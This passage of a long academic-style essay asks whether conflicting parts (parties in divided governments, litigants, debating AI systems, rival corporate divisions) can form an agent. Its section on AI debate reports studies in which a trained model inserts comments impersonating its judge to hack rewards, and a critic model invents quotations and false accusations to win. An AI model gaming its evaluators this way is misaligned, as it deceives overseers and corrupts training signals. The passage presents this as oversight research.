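From 1947 to 1990, the United States Congress passed almost as many major laws when different parties controlled the branches of government as when one party controlled them all, which suggests that opposition between branches did not stop the state from acting. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), the political scientist David Mayhew listed the major laws of each two-year Congress, using journalists' judgments from the time and later assessments by policy specialists. Time's *Will a Divided Congress Mean Gridlock?* reports that his list averaged 13 major laws per Congress under one-party control and 12 under divided control.

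Mayhew's critics found a larger difference by counting in other ways. Howell, Adler and colleagues (2000), in *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94*, showed that the level of his counts drifts over the decades, which makes a simple comparison of averages misleading. They also analyzed his two kinds of judgment separately, and found that divided government reduced the number of laws considered landmarks at the time by about 30% but was associated with more laws that only later specialists considered landmarks. The researchers then sorted all 17,663 public laws of the period into four classes of importance. Divided government had no substantial effect on the number of laws that were important but not landmarks, and it increased the number of trivial ones.

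Their preference for judgments made at the time is reasonable for studying the politics of passing laws, but it affects the answer. Journalists may overrate a bill because it caused a bitter fight, and may miss the value of a quiet compromise that specialists recognise twenty years later. The 30% figure therefore measures the fall in the number of laws that looked major when they passed.

Counting only successes also leaves out what Congress failed to do. Baumgartner and colleagues report that Edwards, Barrett and Peake (1997) found the effect of divided government easier to see in the major bills that fail, and that Binder (1999) found that Congress deals with fewer of the main issues of the day when control is divided. This objection is serious for anyone interested in agency, because an agent that performs twelve important actions but ignores the most urgent problem does much worse than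 one that performs thirteen and deals with it.

Stephen Ansolabehere, Maxwell Palmer and Benjamin Schneer collected significant acts of Congress from 1789 to 2010. One-party control was associated with one more significant act per Congress in the nineteenth century and four more in the twentieth, but it could not explain the large changes over time in how much Congress does. For example, President Richard Nixon was far more successful with a Democratic Congress in 1969 than William McKinley was with a Republican one in 1897. In the Niskanen Center's *Are divided governments the cause of delays and shutdowns*, Schneer adds that divided control had no large effect on the total number of laws.

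The labels "divided" and "unified" are crude. Baumgartner and colleagues call a US government *strongly unified* only if the president's party also has enough senators to end debate without help from the opposition, which was true for just six years between 1946 and 2006. By that standard, the Republican government that shut down in 2025 was only weakly unified, which fits what happened better than "unified" does. They also studied France, where a president may have to work with a prime minister from a rival party. In both countries, more unified governments passed a larger number of important laws, but not more laws overall.

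In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999), Tsebelis tested his own theory on laws about working time and working conditions in fifteen Western European countries from 1981 to 1991. He counted a law as significant if a reference work on labour law included it. As he predicted, governments passed fewer significant laws when their veto players were further apart ideologically. They passed more when they lasted longer, and also when they differed more from their predecessors, presumably because they then had more to undo. Labour law suits the test because parties of the left and right disagree about it in a predictable way. The result may therefore not carry over to subjects such as the environment, on which parties line up differently.

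Recent evidence is also mixed. The 118th Congress, in which different parties controlled the two chambers from 2023 to 2025, passed the fewest bills in decades (Axios, *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades*, 2024). Axios left open whether the cause was divided control or quarrels among Republicans. Volden and Wiseman, who score members of Congress on their success as lawmakers, reported that effective lawmaking continued despite both the divided control and the quarrels.

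These studies suggest that opposition between branches moderately reduces major policy changes but does not affect routine business. The state loses flexibility more than agency, because it may still enforce its old laws consistently. By contrast, a parliament that repeals its predecessor's work every four years passes many laws but pursues no stable goal.

### An opposition that makes threats credible

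Domestic rivalry can make a state more effective abroad. Governments in a crisis have a reason to exaggerate their willingness to fight, so foreign leaders discount their threats. Kenneth Schultz argued in *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (1998) that an opposition party can solve this problem because it wants to replace the government. If the government is bluffing, or is heading for a costly and unpopular war, the opposition gains by speaking out against it. If the opposition supports the threat, foreign leaders have more reason to believe it than if the government had spoken alone.

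Suppose that 50 of 100 governments in such a crisis would fight. All 50 make threats, and 25 of the others bluff, so two-thirds of the threats are genuine. Suppose also that the opposition knows more than foreigners do, and supports 45 of the 50 genuine threats but only 5 of the 25 bluffs. Then 90% of the threats it supports are genuine, compared with 20% of those it doesn't support. Governments that expect the opposition to expose them will also bluff less often, which makes the remaining threats even more believable.

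Schultz's historical cases include the Fashoda crisis of 1898, when Britain demanded that a small French expedition leave a fort on the upper Nile. Leaders of the Liberal opposition publicly supported the Conservative government, and France withdrew. In 1999, Schultz also tested the idea on a large collection of international disputes and found that states were less likely to resist with force when a democracy threatened them.

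Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser challenged that result in 2012. Many disputes in the collection contained no real threat by a government, and a target that doesn't respond with force hasn't necessarily given in. They found no advantage for democracies in a set of cases that recorded demands and whether the target met them. The statistical evidence is therefore weak, though the mechanism could still operate in particular crises. The mechanism also requires an opposition free to dissent. Foreigners learn nothing from the support of a party that always backs the government, so in this case the state benefits from having a part that would be glad to see its government fail.

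### Quarrels inside one government

The parties and branches considered so far oppose each other in public. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison argued that a government is not a single decision-maker, even at a moment of great danger. He studied the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba.

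The usual explanation treats the United States as a rational person who wanted the missiles removed without a nuclear war, and who chose a naval blockade because doing nothing was too weak and an attack was too dangerous. Allison thought this left out how the decision was made. In his *bureaucratic politics* model, officials with different responsibilities, information and ambitions bargain with each other, and the result may be something that none of them would have chosen alone. The military chiefs pressed for an air strike, while Robert Kennedy and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, came to favour a blockade. The president became less interested in a strike when the air force could not guarantee that it would destroy every missile. Earlier, a reconnaissance flight over western Cuba had taken place about ten days after officials decided on it, partly because the air force and the Central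 Intelligence Agency disputed who should fly.

Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that Allison understated the president's power. Kennedy chose his advisers, decided whose arguments to hear and could overrule all of them. If Krasner is right, the bargaining informed one man's decision. But then the government is coherent because a single person controls it, which doesn't cover actions that the leader never ordered. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without permission from Moscow. Anyone who treated the Soviet Union as one agent would have read the attack as a deliberate escalation.

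A defender of the state's agency can accept most of Allison's account, since Dennett never expected the intentional stance to predict every detail. But in October 1962, the stance predicted the general aim of the United States much more reliably than its most important choice, which was between a blockade and a bombing raid that might have started a nuclear war.

The political scientist Alexander Wendt gave the best-known defence of the opposing view in *The State as Person in International Theory* (2004). Like List, he argued from the success of explanations that refer to what states want and believe. He thought this success would be very surprising if those explanations referred to nothing real. He distinguished several senses in which a state might be a person. He was most confident that states have intentions that aren't reducible to those of individuals, and more tentative about whether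 states resemble living organisms. He treated the idea that they are conscious as speculation.

Moen would answer that the officials' own minds explain the same events. Such an explanation requires a lot of information: to explain one decision, Allison needed to know what each official wanted and said. His history also shows that this kind of explanation can reveal things that talk of the state's intentions obscures. Wendt's argument is therefore strongest for behaviour that survives changes of personnel, such as an alliance that lasts through ten governments, and weakest for a decision made by a few people in a week.

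### Civil war

Allison's officials carried out the president's decision even after losing the argument over it, whereas a civil war begins when the losing side refuses to go along. Abraham Lincoln won the US presidential election of November 1860 with about 40% of the vote and without carrying any state that allowed slavery. He had promised to keep slavery out of the western territories. Seven southern states declared secession before he took office in March 1861, and four more followed after fighting began in April.

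Przeworski's calculation helps explain the timing of secession. Southern politicians had often controlled the presidency and could block laws in the Senate, so they had good reason to wait after earlier defeats. Lincoln had now won without them, and they would be increasingly outnumbered as new states without slavery joined. They were moving towards the bottom row of the table, where a party obeys only to avoid the damage of a war, and many of them expected a short war. But the calculation doesn't explain why they valued slavery enough to fight for it.

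Madison's safeguard failed for a related reason. He had relied on a large country having many overlapping interests, so that people who opposed each other on one issue would need each other on the next. By 1860 slavery had divided churches, parties and regional economies along much the same line. The compromises that had worked for decades depended on politicians with allies on both sides, and few such politicians remained.

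The war divided the territory between two group agents. The seceding states formed the Confederacy, which had its own constitution, president, army and currency, and could plan campaigns and raise loans. The United States continued to hold elections, borrow and conduct diplomacy, but it could no longer enforce its decisions in the South. Other governments had to decide whom they were dealing with. Britain declared itself neutral in May 1861, which treated both sides as parties to a war, but it never recognised the Confederacy as a state. After the North won, the Fourteenth Amendment of 1868 treated only the United States as a continuing debtor, confirming its public debt and voiding the debts of the rebellion.

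## Opposed advocates before a judge, in courts and in AI debate

Unlike a state, which has to survive the conflict between its political parties, a court in an adversarial trial depends on conflict for its information. When a customer sues a builder over an unfinished house, the customer's lawyer looks for evidence that the builder broke the contract. The builder's lawyer looks for evidence that the builder kept it, or that it was invalid. Each client pays their own lawyer, who also questions the other side's witnesses to try to discredit them. A judge, who earns the same salary whoever wins, hears both sides and decides. If the builder loses and won't pay, officers of the court can seize his property.

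In French investigations of the most serious crimes, a judge directs the search for evidence both for and against the suspect. This *inquisitorial* approach seems more sensible than the adversarial one, since a single neutral person could look for everything that two partisans would.

### Why one investigator may stop halfway

In *Advocates* (1999), Dewatripont and Tirole gave an economic reason to prefer the two partisans. They assumed that an investigator's pay can depend on the final decision but not on how hard he searched, which is hard for others to observe.

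Suppose a court can make the builder pay the whole loss, make him pay nothing, or split it. One search may find evidence for the customer, and a separate search may find evidence for the builder. Each search costs €1,000 in time and effort. If only one succeeds, the court decides for the side that evidence supports. If both succeed or both fail, the court splits the loss.

A single investigator who earned his fee for a split would collect it by doing nothing, so the court must pay him only when it decides for one side. His chance of being paid is then:

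| Chance that each search succeeds | Chance of a fee after one search | Chance of a fee after both |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 48% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 48% |

In the top row, the second search raises his chance by only 8 percentage points, because it may cancel what he has already found. It is worth €1,000 to him only if the fee is at least €12,500. At a fee of €12,500, he would earn €6,000 on average for €2,000 of work. In the other two rows, no fee would persuade him to carry out both searches.

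Now suppose the court employs two advocates and pays each only when her side wins. If each search succeeds 40% of the time, an advocate wins when she finds evidence and her opponent doesn't, which happens 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6). A fee of about €4,200 covers her costs, and the court pays the two advocates about €2,000 in total on average. The same fee works when searches succeed 60% of the time. An advocate's evidence may still cancel her opponent's, but she never cancels her own because she searches for only one side.

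Having opposed advocates also makes it harder to hide evidence. The single investigator loses his fee if he reports evidence for both sides, so he gains by hiding the evidence for one of them. An advocate also hides evidence that hurts her client, but her opponent is looking for it.

The conclusion relies partly on the rule that pay depends on the decision. *Partisan Advocates* drops this rule and allows contracts that reward the information itself, but still finds that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents. Neither model shows that neutral investigators are lazy in practice. A French investigating judge, for example, receives a salary whatever the outcome, and may look for evidence on both sides out of professional pride or concern for their career.

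### When opponents reveal the truth

Even after evidence has been found, the people who have it may keep it to themselves. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They assumed that the parties can withhold information but can't forge it.

Their first result is that competition may be unnecessary. Suppose an inspector has graded the builder's work from 1 to 10, and the builder can show the judge the report or withhold it. A builder with a 10 will show it. A judge who sees no report can infer that the grade is at most 9, so a builder with a 9 will show his report too, and the same reasoning continues down the scale. A judge who reasons this way learns the grade from the builder alone. But she needs to know that the report exists and what the builder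 wants. A less sophisticated judge might infer nothing from his silence, and a builder with a 3 would then withhold his report.

Adding an opponent doesn't always help such a judge. If the customer paid in cash so that both parties could evade tax, neither will mention the payment. Competition is more useful when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because whenever the judge is about to reach the wrong conclusion, one party would benefit from the right one and so has a reason to correct her. Conflict can make up for a judge's lack of skill, provided that the party who would gain from a fact can prove it. This is one reason many courts order each side to hand over relevant documents before the trial.

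Comparisons of adversarial and inquisitorial procedures reach different conclusions depending on their assumptions about the judge and the evidence. In Shin's model, from *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, the adversarial procedure is strictly better even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) finds that neither procedure is always better. It assumes that an adversarial court relies on the most favourable evidence from each side, and an inquisitorial court on the average of a neutral sample. If five valuers put the cost of repairs at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 22 thousand euros, the customer will call the one who said 22 and the builder the one who said 8. A judge who takes the midpoint gets 15, whereas the average of all five is 12. However, the parties know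 their own case and may find evidence that an official would miss.

Laboratory experiments give evidence both for and against adversarial fact-finding. In the early 1970s the psychologists Allan Lind and John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker had law students buy facts about a case, some as partisan lawyers and some as neutral investigators. The partisans searched harder than the neutral investigators mainly when the first facts went against their client. This extra searching protected the weaker side, but it also made the evidence look more evenly balanced than it was. In 2000 Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues found that judge-led questioning revealed a hidden fact more often when only one party knew it, while adversarial questioning did better when the opponent had some clue to it.

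Unequal resources can remove the benefit of having opponents. In *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, Demougin and Deffains calculate that a given level of justice always costs society less under the adversarial procedure, but that the inquisitorial one may still be preferable because the state controls all the spending on investigation. If only the builder in the earlier example can afford a search, he wins 40% of the time and the court splits the loss the rest of the time. The customer never wins outright, even when strong evidence against the builder exists, because nobody looks for it.

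### Debate between AI systems

AI researchers have borrowed this design to supervise systems whose work people can't easily check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each system is trained to win. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

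A debate about counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge could catch a strong liar. Suppose one system, Alice, claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them all. But Alice must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and if her two figures add up to 78,500, at least one is false. Her opponent, Bob, points to a false one, and Alice must divide that range again. After about twenty divisions, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

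Irving and colleagues express the general idea in the language of complexity theory. Let H(q, x, y) be the judge's verdict on question q after Alice says x and Bob replies y. Alice wins a two-turn debate if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, she can make some statement x that the judge accepts after every possible reply from Bob. Longer debates alternate "some" and "every" in the same way. With perfect players, a judge limited to fast calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. The researchers call this an analogy, since real systems don't play perfectly and people aren't algorithms. They also worry that human judges might believe whatever fits their existing opinions.

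Unlike the two sides in a trial, both systems in the original proposal may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. But most experiments have assigned the debaters opposite answers, as the proposal's own first experiment did. In that experiment, the debaters could see a picture of a handwritten digit, but the judge, a simple image classifier, could see only the pixels revealed to it. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% when the debaters chose them. That figure fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater didn't have to commit to one false digit in advance. The honest debater's advantage therefore came partly from the rules, which also prevented the debaters from faking pixels.

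Early experiments with language gave mixed results. Judges who could read a story only under a strict time limit did not answer questions about it significantly better with the help of debates of one or two turns. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used longer debates between people and let the judge ask questions. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported that judges became more accurate when the models debating were trained to win, but not when a lone adviser was trained to persuade them. In both later experiments, the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see, so the gains don't show whether debate helps a judge who has all the evidence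 but can't understand it.

### What a critic adds

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested that harder case on programming problems and visual puzzles. The judge saw the problem and a stronger model's answer. In debate, the judge also heard from a critic, which was free to agree with the answer. The researchers scored judges on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. For three of five pairs of models, debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points compared with a judge who heard only the model defend its own answer. For one of those three, the gain was only 7 points under a simpler prompt. Scores rose mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. Debate had no measurable effect for the other two pairs.

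In the pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. The critic had no such advantage in the other pairs, where the judge often stopped checking and summarised the critic instead. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. One independent critique produced almost all the improvement and further rounds of argument added little, which suggests that a second opinion may be more valuable than a long debate.

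Debate may matter more during training, when a model can learn its judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model, which they call Alice, to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. In debate training, a critic called Bob argued that Alice's solution was wrong, and each received a reward equal to their share of the judge's eight votes. Without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, eventually in almost every answer, and her accuracy fell even as her rewards rose.

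With Bob present, her accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% for a model trained with the correct answers. The gain of two percentage points is small, but accuracy then stayed close to its peak. That stability matters more, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop the training.

### Judges who can be misled

Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs he wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting critiques to 150 words, but this kept him from explaining subtle errors fully. When they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and shortening its replies, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the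 judge more reliable, although she too used capital letters and accusations.

In another test, the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side was right. He improved slowly, although a separate test showed that he could learn to recognise correct solutions. So a critic may be able to recognise the truth and still fail to convince the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, the critic will learn to trick the judge unless a rule restrains it.

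People may be better judges than weak AI models, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The experiments tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing on both sides. Each person chose between two statements before and after the discussion. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate about the statements, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single adviser. But the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished only moderately above it, so some of its gain may be due to an unlucky start.

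AI judges varied much more. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The best human result, 65.3% accuracy, came from combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence. Letting the judges discuss the case after the debate did not improve accuracy.

If weak judges struggle with arguments, the advisers could try to settle their differences before the judge decides. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using 620 difficult questions that two expert models had answered differently. In debate, each model had to defend its first answer. In the collaborative version, both models looked for the point that caused their disagreement, and either could change its mind. Weak judges were right 62.1% of the time after collaboration, 57.0%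 after seeing two independent opinions, and 49.2% after debate.

These results count against the idea that conflict always helps, but they don't show that collaboration can replace it. The expert models eventually agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and one judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the experts in effect made the decisions. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are broadly honest, but a supervisor may not be able to assume this. If both experts wanted to deceive the judge, their agreement would make it easier. With stronger judges, debate also did slightly better than collaboration.

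### Parts of an agent or tools of a judge

For the design to work, advocates need shared rules about evidence as well as opposed interests, because a critic who can invent quotations gains more from inventing them than from searching for real ones. They also need roughly equal means, a judge who can tell a good argument from a bad one, and a decision that binds them. If the builder could ignore the verdict, neither side would have much reason to gather evidence. In AI training, the verdict binds automatically because it determines the reward.

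It's less clear that the advocates are part of the agent that decides. The builder and the customer are poor candidates, since they want money and leave when the case ends. Their lawyers are better candidates, because they follow the court's procedures in case after case and serve as what List and Pettit call a group's eyes and ears. They don't need to care about justice to do this, just as the student in the space race didn't need to care about geopolitics.

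However, an observer could treat the judge as the agent and the lawyers as instruments she uses to learn about the world. If she dismissed them, she could still investigate and decide, though perhaps less well, whereas a parliament that dismissed all its rival members would have nobody left to pass a law. On this view, a trial with one judge is only weak evidence that conflicting parts can form an agent, and better evidence that an existing agent can improve its beliefs by making other agents compete.

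A court behaves like a single agent that applies the law when the opposing advocates are evenly matched, but not when one is much better. When both sides search equally well, the verdict follows the facts, and an observer who knows the facts can predict it without knowing who the lawyers are. If a rich client hires a much better lawyer, the verdict may change even though the facts haven't.

Whether AI debaters are parts of a single agent depends on when the debate takes place. Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly for training, after which a system could answer questions without an opponent. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a single model played both Alice and Bob, so the debaters were two roles with opposite rewards. An opponent used only in training is a tool for shaping another agent. But if a system held a debate before every action and then did what the judge decided,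 the debaters would be parts of it, much like the actor and the critic in reinforcement learning. The system could reliably pursue correct answers even though each debater was trying only to win.

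## Corporations whose teams compete

The headquarters of a large company is somewhat like a judge, because rival divisions bring it their best arguments and it decides which gets the money. But headquarters has more power over the divisions than a judge has over litigants, since it can cut a division's budget, replace its manager or close it.

Companies rarely need drastic measures to function day to day, even though their departments want incompatible things. The economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March explained how they manage in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They described a company as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others, whereas economists had usually treated it as one person who maximises profit. The coalition's goals are the result of past bargaining, which never settles everything, so the goals may contradict each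 other.

### Acting without settling the conflict

A furniture company's sales department wants every model in stock so that it never disappoints a customer. The factory wants to make one model for weeks at a time, because changing the machines is expensive. The finance department wants as little money as possible tied up in unsold furniture. No production plan fully satisfies all three.

According to Cyert and March, a company whose departments compete mostly avoids resolving the conflict between their goals. Each department makes the decisions in its own area to suit its own goal, so the sales manager sets discounts and the factory manager sets the production schedule. Each aims for a set level, such as 5% more sales than last year, and once it reaches that level, it can leave resources for the others.

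The company also attends to its goals one at a time. After customers complain about late deliveries, managers build up stock. A year later, they worry about the storage bill and reduce the stock again. Nobody has to decide whether the two policies are compatible, because they are never considered together.

Spare resources, which Cyert and March called *organisational slack*, can absorb any remaining conflict. If the warehouse is half empty, the sales department can have its stock and the factory can have its long production runs. Budgets also limit conflict, since managers usually start from last year's figures and argue only about the changes.

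These habits keep a company running, but they don't make it consistent. The furniture company pays to build up stock and then pays to clear it, rather like a parliament caught in a majority cycle. Slack also tends to disappear in a recession, when the departments' demands are hardest to reconcile.

A company of this kind can still be highly predictable. Cyert and March built a model from the rules that a department store's staff followed to set prices, and it predicted 188 of 197 regular prices to the penny. This is weaker evidence of agency than it appears, because the main rule was to add a standard mark-up to the cost and round the result. Someone could make the same predictions without knowing the store's goals. Routines explain how a divided company keeps operating, but not how it changes direction when its circumstances change.

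### Headquarters and the budget

A company can change direction when somebody has the power to move its money. Unlike the veto players in a state, a division can't block a change to its own budget. *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (Stein, 1997) argues that this power can make a company worth more than its divisions would be separately. Stein calls shifting funds from one project to another *winner-picking*.

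In a simple example, two businesses can each borrow €5 million a year. Every year one of them, not always the same one, can earn 20% on whatever it invests, while the other can earn only 4%. As independent firms they earn €1.2 million between them. If one company owned both and borrowed the same €10 million, headquarters could put all of it into the better business and earn €2 million. A bank that lent to both firms couldn't do this, because it has no right to take money from one borrower and give it to the other.

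This result is possible even if each division fights for the whole €10 million, provided that headquarters can tell which has the better prospects and wants to fund it. Stein suggested that headquarters may judge prospects better when it oversees a small and focused set of projects. It also has a reason to fund the better division, since even a chief executive who just enjoys running an empire will usually prefer a valuable empire to a worthless one of the same size.

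Some companies do behave this way. Giroud and Mueller's *Capital and Labor Reallocation within Firms* (2015) examines what happened when one of a company's plants gained new investment opportunities, for instance because a new airline route made it easier for managers to visit. Companies that were short of funds moved capital and labour to it from their other plants, especially plants that were less productive, far from headquarters or outside the main business. Overall, these companies became more productive. Companies with plenty of money showed no sign of doing this, which fits Cyert and March's view that spare resources make hard choices unnecessary.

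Under winner-picking, managers who expect headquarters to take their division's earnings have less reason to produce any. Gautier and Heider (2002), in *The Benefit and Cost of Winner-Picking*, add that the winners are tempted to live off what the losers earn. Brusco and Panunzi, in *Reallocation of Corporate Resources and Managerial Incentives in Internal Capital Markets*, show that a company could therefore be worth less than its businesses would be separately, even if headquarters always funded the best projects.

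### When weak divisions get too much

Other economists doubt that headquarters funds the best projects. In *The Cost of Diversity* (2000), Rajan, Servaes and Zingales modelled a company whose headquarters has limited power over its division managers. Each manager can make an investment that pays off for the whole company if the other division cooperates, or one that protects his own position. *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment* (1998), the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an earlier version of the paper, uses Gucci's handbags and perfumes as an example. Both lines profit from the brand's reputation for quality, but either could raise its own profits at the other's expense by cutting its quality.

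In this model, similar divisions cause little trouble, and money goes to the one with better prospects. As the divisions become more unequal, their managers are more tempted to protect themselves. Headquarters can then secure their cooperation only by moving money from the division with better prospects to the one with worse.

Rajan and colleagues tested this prediction on data from American companies from 1979 to 1993. The data contained 108,050 observations, each covering one line of business in one company for one year. Companies with several lines of business were worth on average 9.6% less than comparable companies with only one, although some were worth more. The more the divisions' opportunities differed, the more money went to divisions with poorer opportunities and the less the company was worth.

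It is puzzling that headquarters would placate a troublesome manager by giving his division factories when it could pay him in cash. Scharfstein and Stein (2000), in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, trace the problem to the chief executive. In their model, a manager can spend his time running his division or making himself attractive to other employers, for example by speaking at industry conferences. The manager of a weak division gives up little by neglecting it, so he is more likely to court other employers. When he threatens to leave, the chief executive has to offer him something to stay.

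Suppose a division manager would accept either €300,000 in extra pay or a new factory for his division, and that the factory would earn the company €1 million less than the same investment in a strong division. An owner would choose the extra pay. A chief executive who holds 2% of the shares loses only €20,000 by choosing the factory, and she saves €300,000 in a budget she can partly spend on things she enjoys. Even if she couldn't spend that money, lower wages would raise reported profits, which would help her if she planned to sell shares soon.

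Scharfstein and Stein also derive a limit on the waste. Let γ be the manager's private benefit as a share of his division's output, and φ the chief executive's benefit as a share of the company's. The last euro invested in the strong division can then earn at most

1 + γ/φ

times as much as the last euro invested in the weak one. If both shares are 5%, it can earn up to twice as much. If the chief executive owned everything, φ would be 1 and the difference could be no more than 5%.

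These two models give different pictures of the company as an agent. In the model of Rajan and colleagues, subsidising the weak division is a sensible policy for the whole company, because the alternative is a more damaging fight. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, the subsidy benefits two managers at the owners' expense. Scharfstein's data from 1998 favour the second explanation. Divisions of conglomerates (companies with many unrelated businesses) hardly adjusted their investment to the prospects of their industries, but they adjusted it more when top managers owned more of the company. If the subsidies were the best policy available, ownership would have no obvious reason to matter.

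Judith Chevalier objected in 1999 that a conglomerate's divisions may differ from independent firms in ways the data don't record. Robert Gertner, Eric Powers and Scharfstein partly met this objection by following the same divisions before and after they became independent. They found that a division's investment depended much less on its prospects while it belonged to a conglomerate. The value gap is harder to interpret. José Manuel Campa and Simi Kedia challenged some of the evidence for it, arguing that companies may diversify because their original business is already doing badly.

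A conglomerate that invests without regard to its divisions' prospects would fail Jørgensen and colleagues' test as an agent that wants profit. It might pass as an agent that wants to keep its division managers content, since someone who assumed that goal could predict that weak divisions would get more money than their prospects justified. Misdirected capital is therefore better evidence that these companies serve their owners poorly than that they have no goals.

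Rivalry can also waste effort without moving any money. Scharfstein and Stein describe two average divisions whose managers spend time improving their bargaining positions only because each expects the other to do the same. The chief executive, the investors and the managers themselves would all be better off if both managers stopped.

### Prizes for beating a colleague

Division managers compete for capital, while their employees often compete for promotions and bonuses. Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen analysed such contests in 1981 as *tournaments*, in which the person who produces most wins a fixed prize, however small the margin. A tournament lets an employer reward effort without measuring output exactly, because the employer only needs to know who did better. Bad luck that hits everyone, such as a recession, doesn't affect the ranking. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch,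 2009) quotes a 1999 estimate that a quarter of the 500 largest American companies tied some pay to how employees compared with one another.

A worker can also win by making a colleague do worse. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, took this into account and concluded that some narrowing of pay differences among rivals is efficient because it reduces uncooperative behaviour.

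A simple version with two identical workers shows why. The winner earns W more than the loser. Each worker chooses an amount of effort e, which costs him e²/2, and an amount of sabotage s, which costs him cs²/2. Each unit of effort adds one unit to his own output, and each unit of sabotage destroys k units of his rival's. In an even contest, one more unit of output raises his chance of winning by g, which is smaller when luck matters more.

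One more unit of effort is worth Wg to the worker and costs him e, so he keeps adding effort until

e = Wg

One more unit of sabotage puts him k units further ahead of his rival. It is worth Wgk and costs him cs, so he chooses

s = Wgk/c

His rival does the same to him. Each worker's net output is what he produces minus what his rival destroys:

e − ks = Wg(1 − k²/c)

A bigger prize raises output if k² is less than c but lowers it if k² is greater than c, because the extra sabotage then destroys more than the extra effort produces.

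For example, if c is 1, a large enough prize makes Wg equal 10. If k is 0.5, each worker then produces 10 units and loses 2.5 to sabotage, for a net gain of 7.5. If k is 1.5, he still produces 10 but loses 22.5, for a net loss of 12.5 units that he or the company would have had without the contest. Doubling the prize would double the net gain or loss.

Even when k² is well below c, sabotage is a reason to offer smaller prizes. The company has to pay its workers enough to make up for their effort, including the effort they put into sabotaging each other. If a unit of output is worth 1, the value of the output minus this pay is highest at Wg = 1 when sabotage is impossible and at Wg = 0.6 when k²/c is 0.25, so the best prize is 40% smaller in the second case. To keep the large prize, an employer has to deter sabotage, for instance by punishing it, or make it less harmful, for instance by having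 rivals work separately.

### Sabotage in experiments

People who sabotage colleagues hide it, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. Harbring and Irlenbusch had 336 students in Germany play a game in groups of four. One played the employer and chose the total wages and the gap between the winner's and losers' pay. The other three chose how much effort and sabotage to put in over 30 rounds, and each unit of sabotage lowered the output of both rivals. With a prize gap of 120 points, self-interested players should choose 35 units of effort and 10 of sabotage. Each player would then lose 20 units of output to sabotage by the other two, more than half of what that player had produced.

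Effort and sabotage both rose with the prize gap, as the theory predicts. When the employer raised everyone's wages without changing the gap, players worked harder but sabotaged as much as before. They sabotaged less when the instructions called it "sabotage" instead of giving it a neutral label. Sabotage also fell when the group could exchange messages, because some groups agreed on flat pay in return for more output. The groups stayed together for all 30 rounds, which probably made such agreements easier to keep.

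Sabotage can also discourage effort. In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010) paid people to prepare envelopes and, in some sessions, let them judge one another's work. Tournaments increased effort only when participants could not mark each other down.

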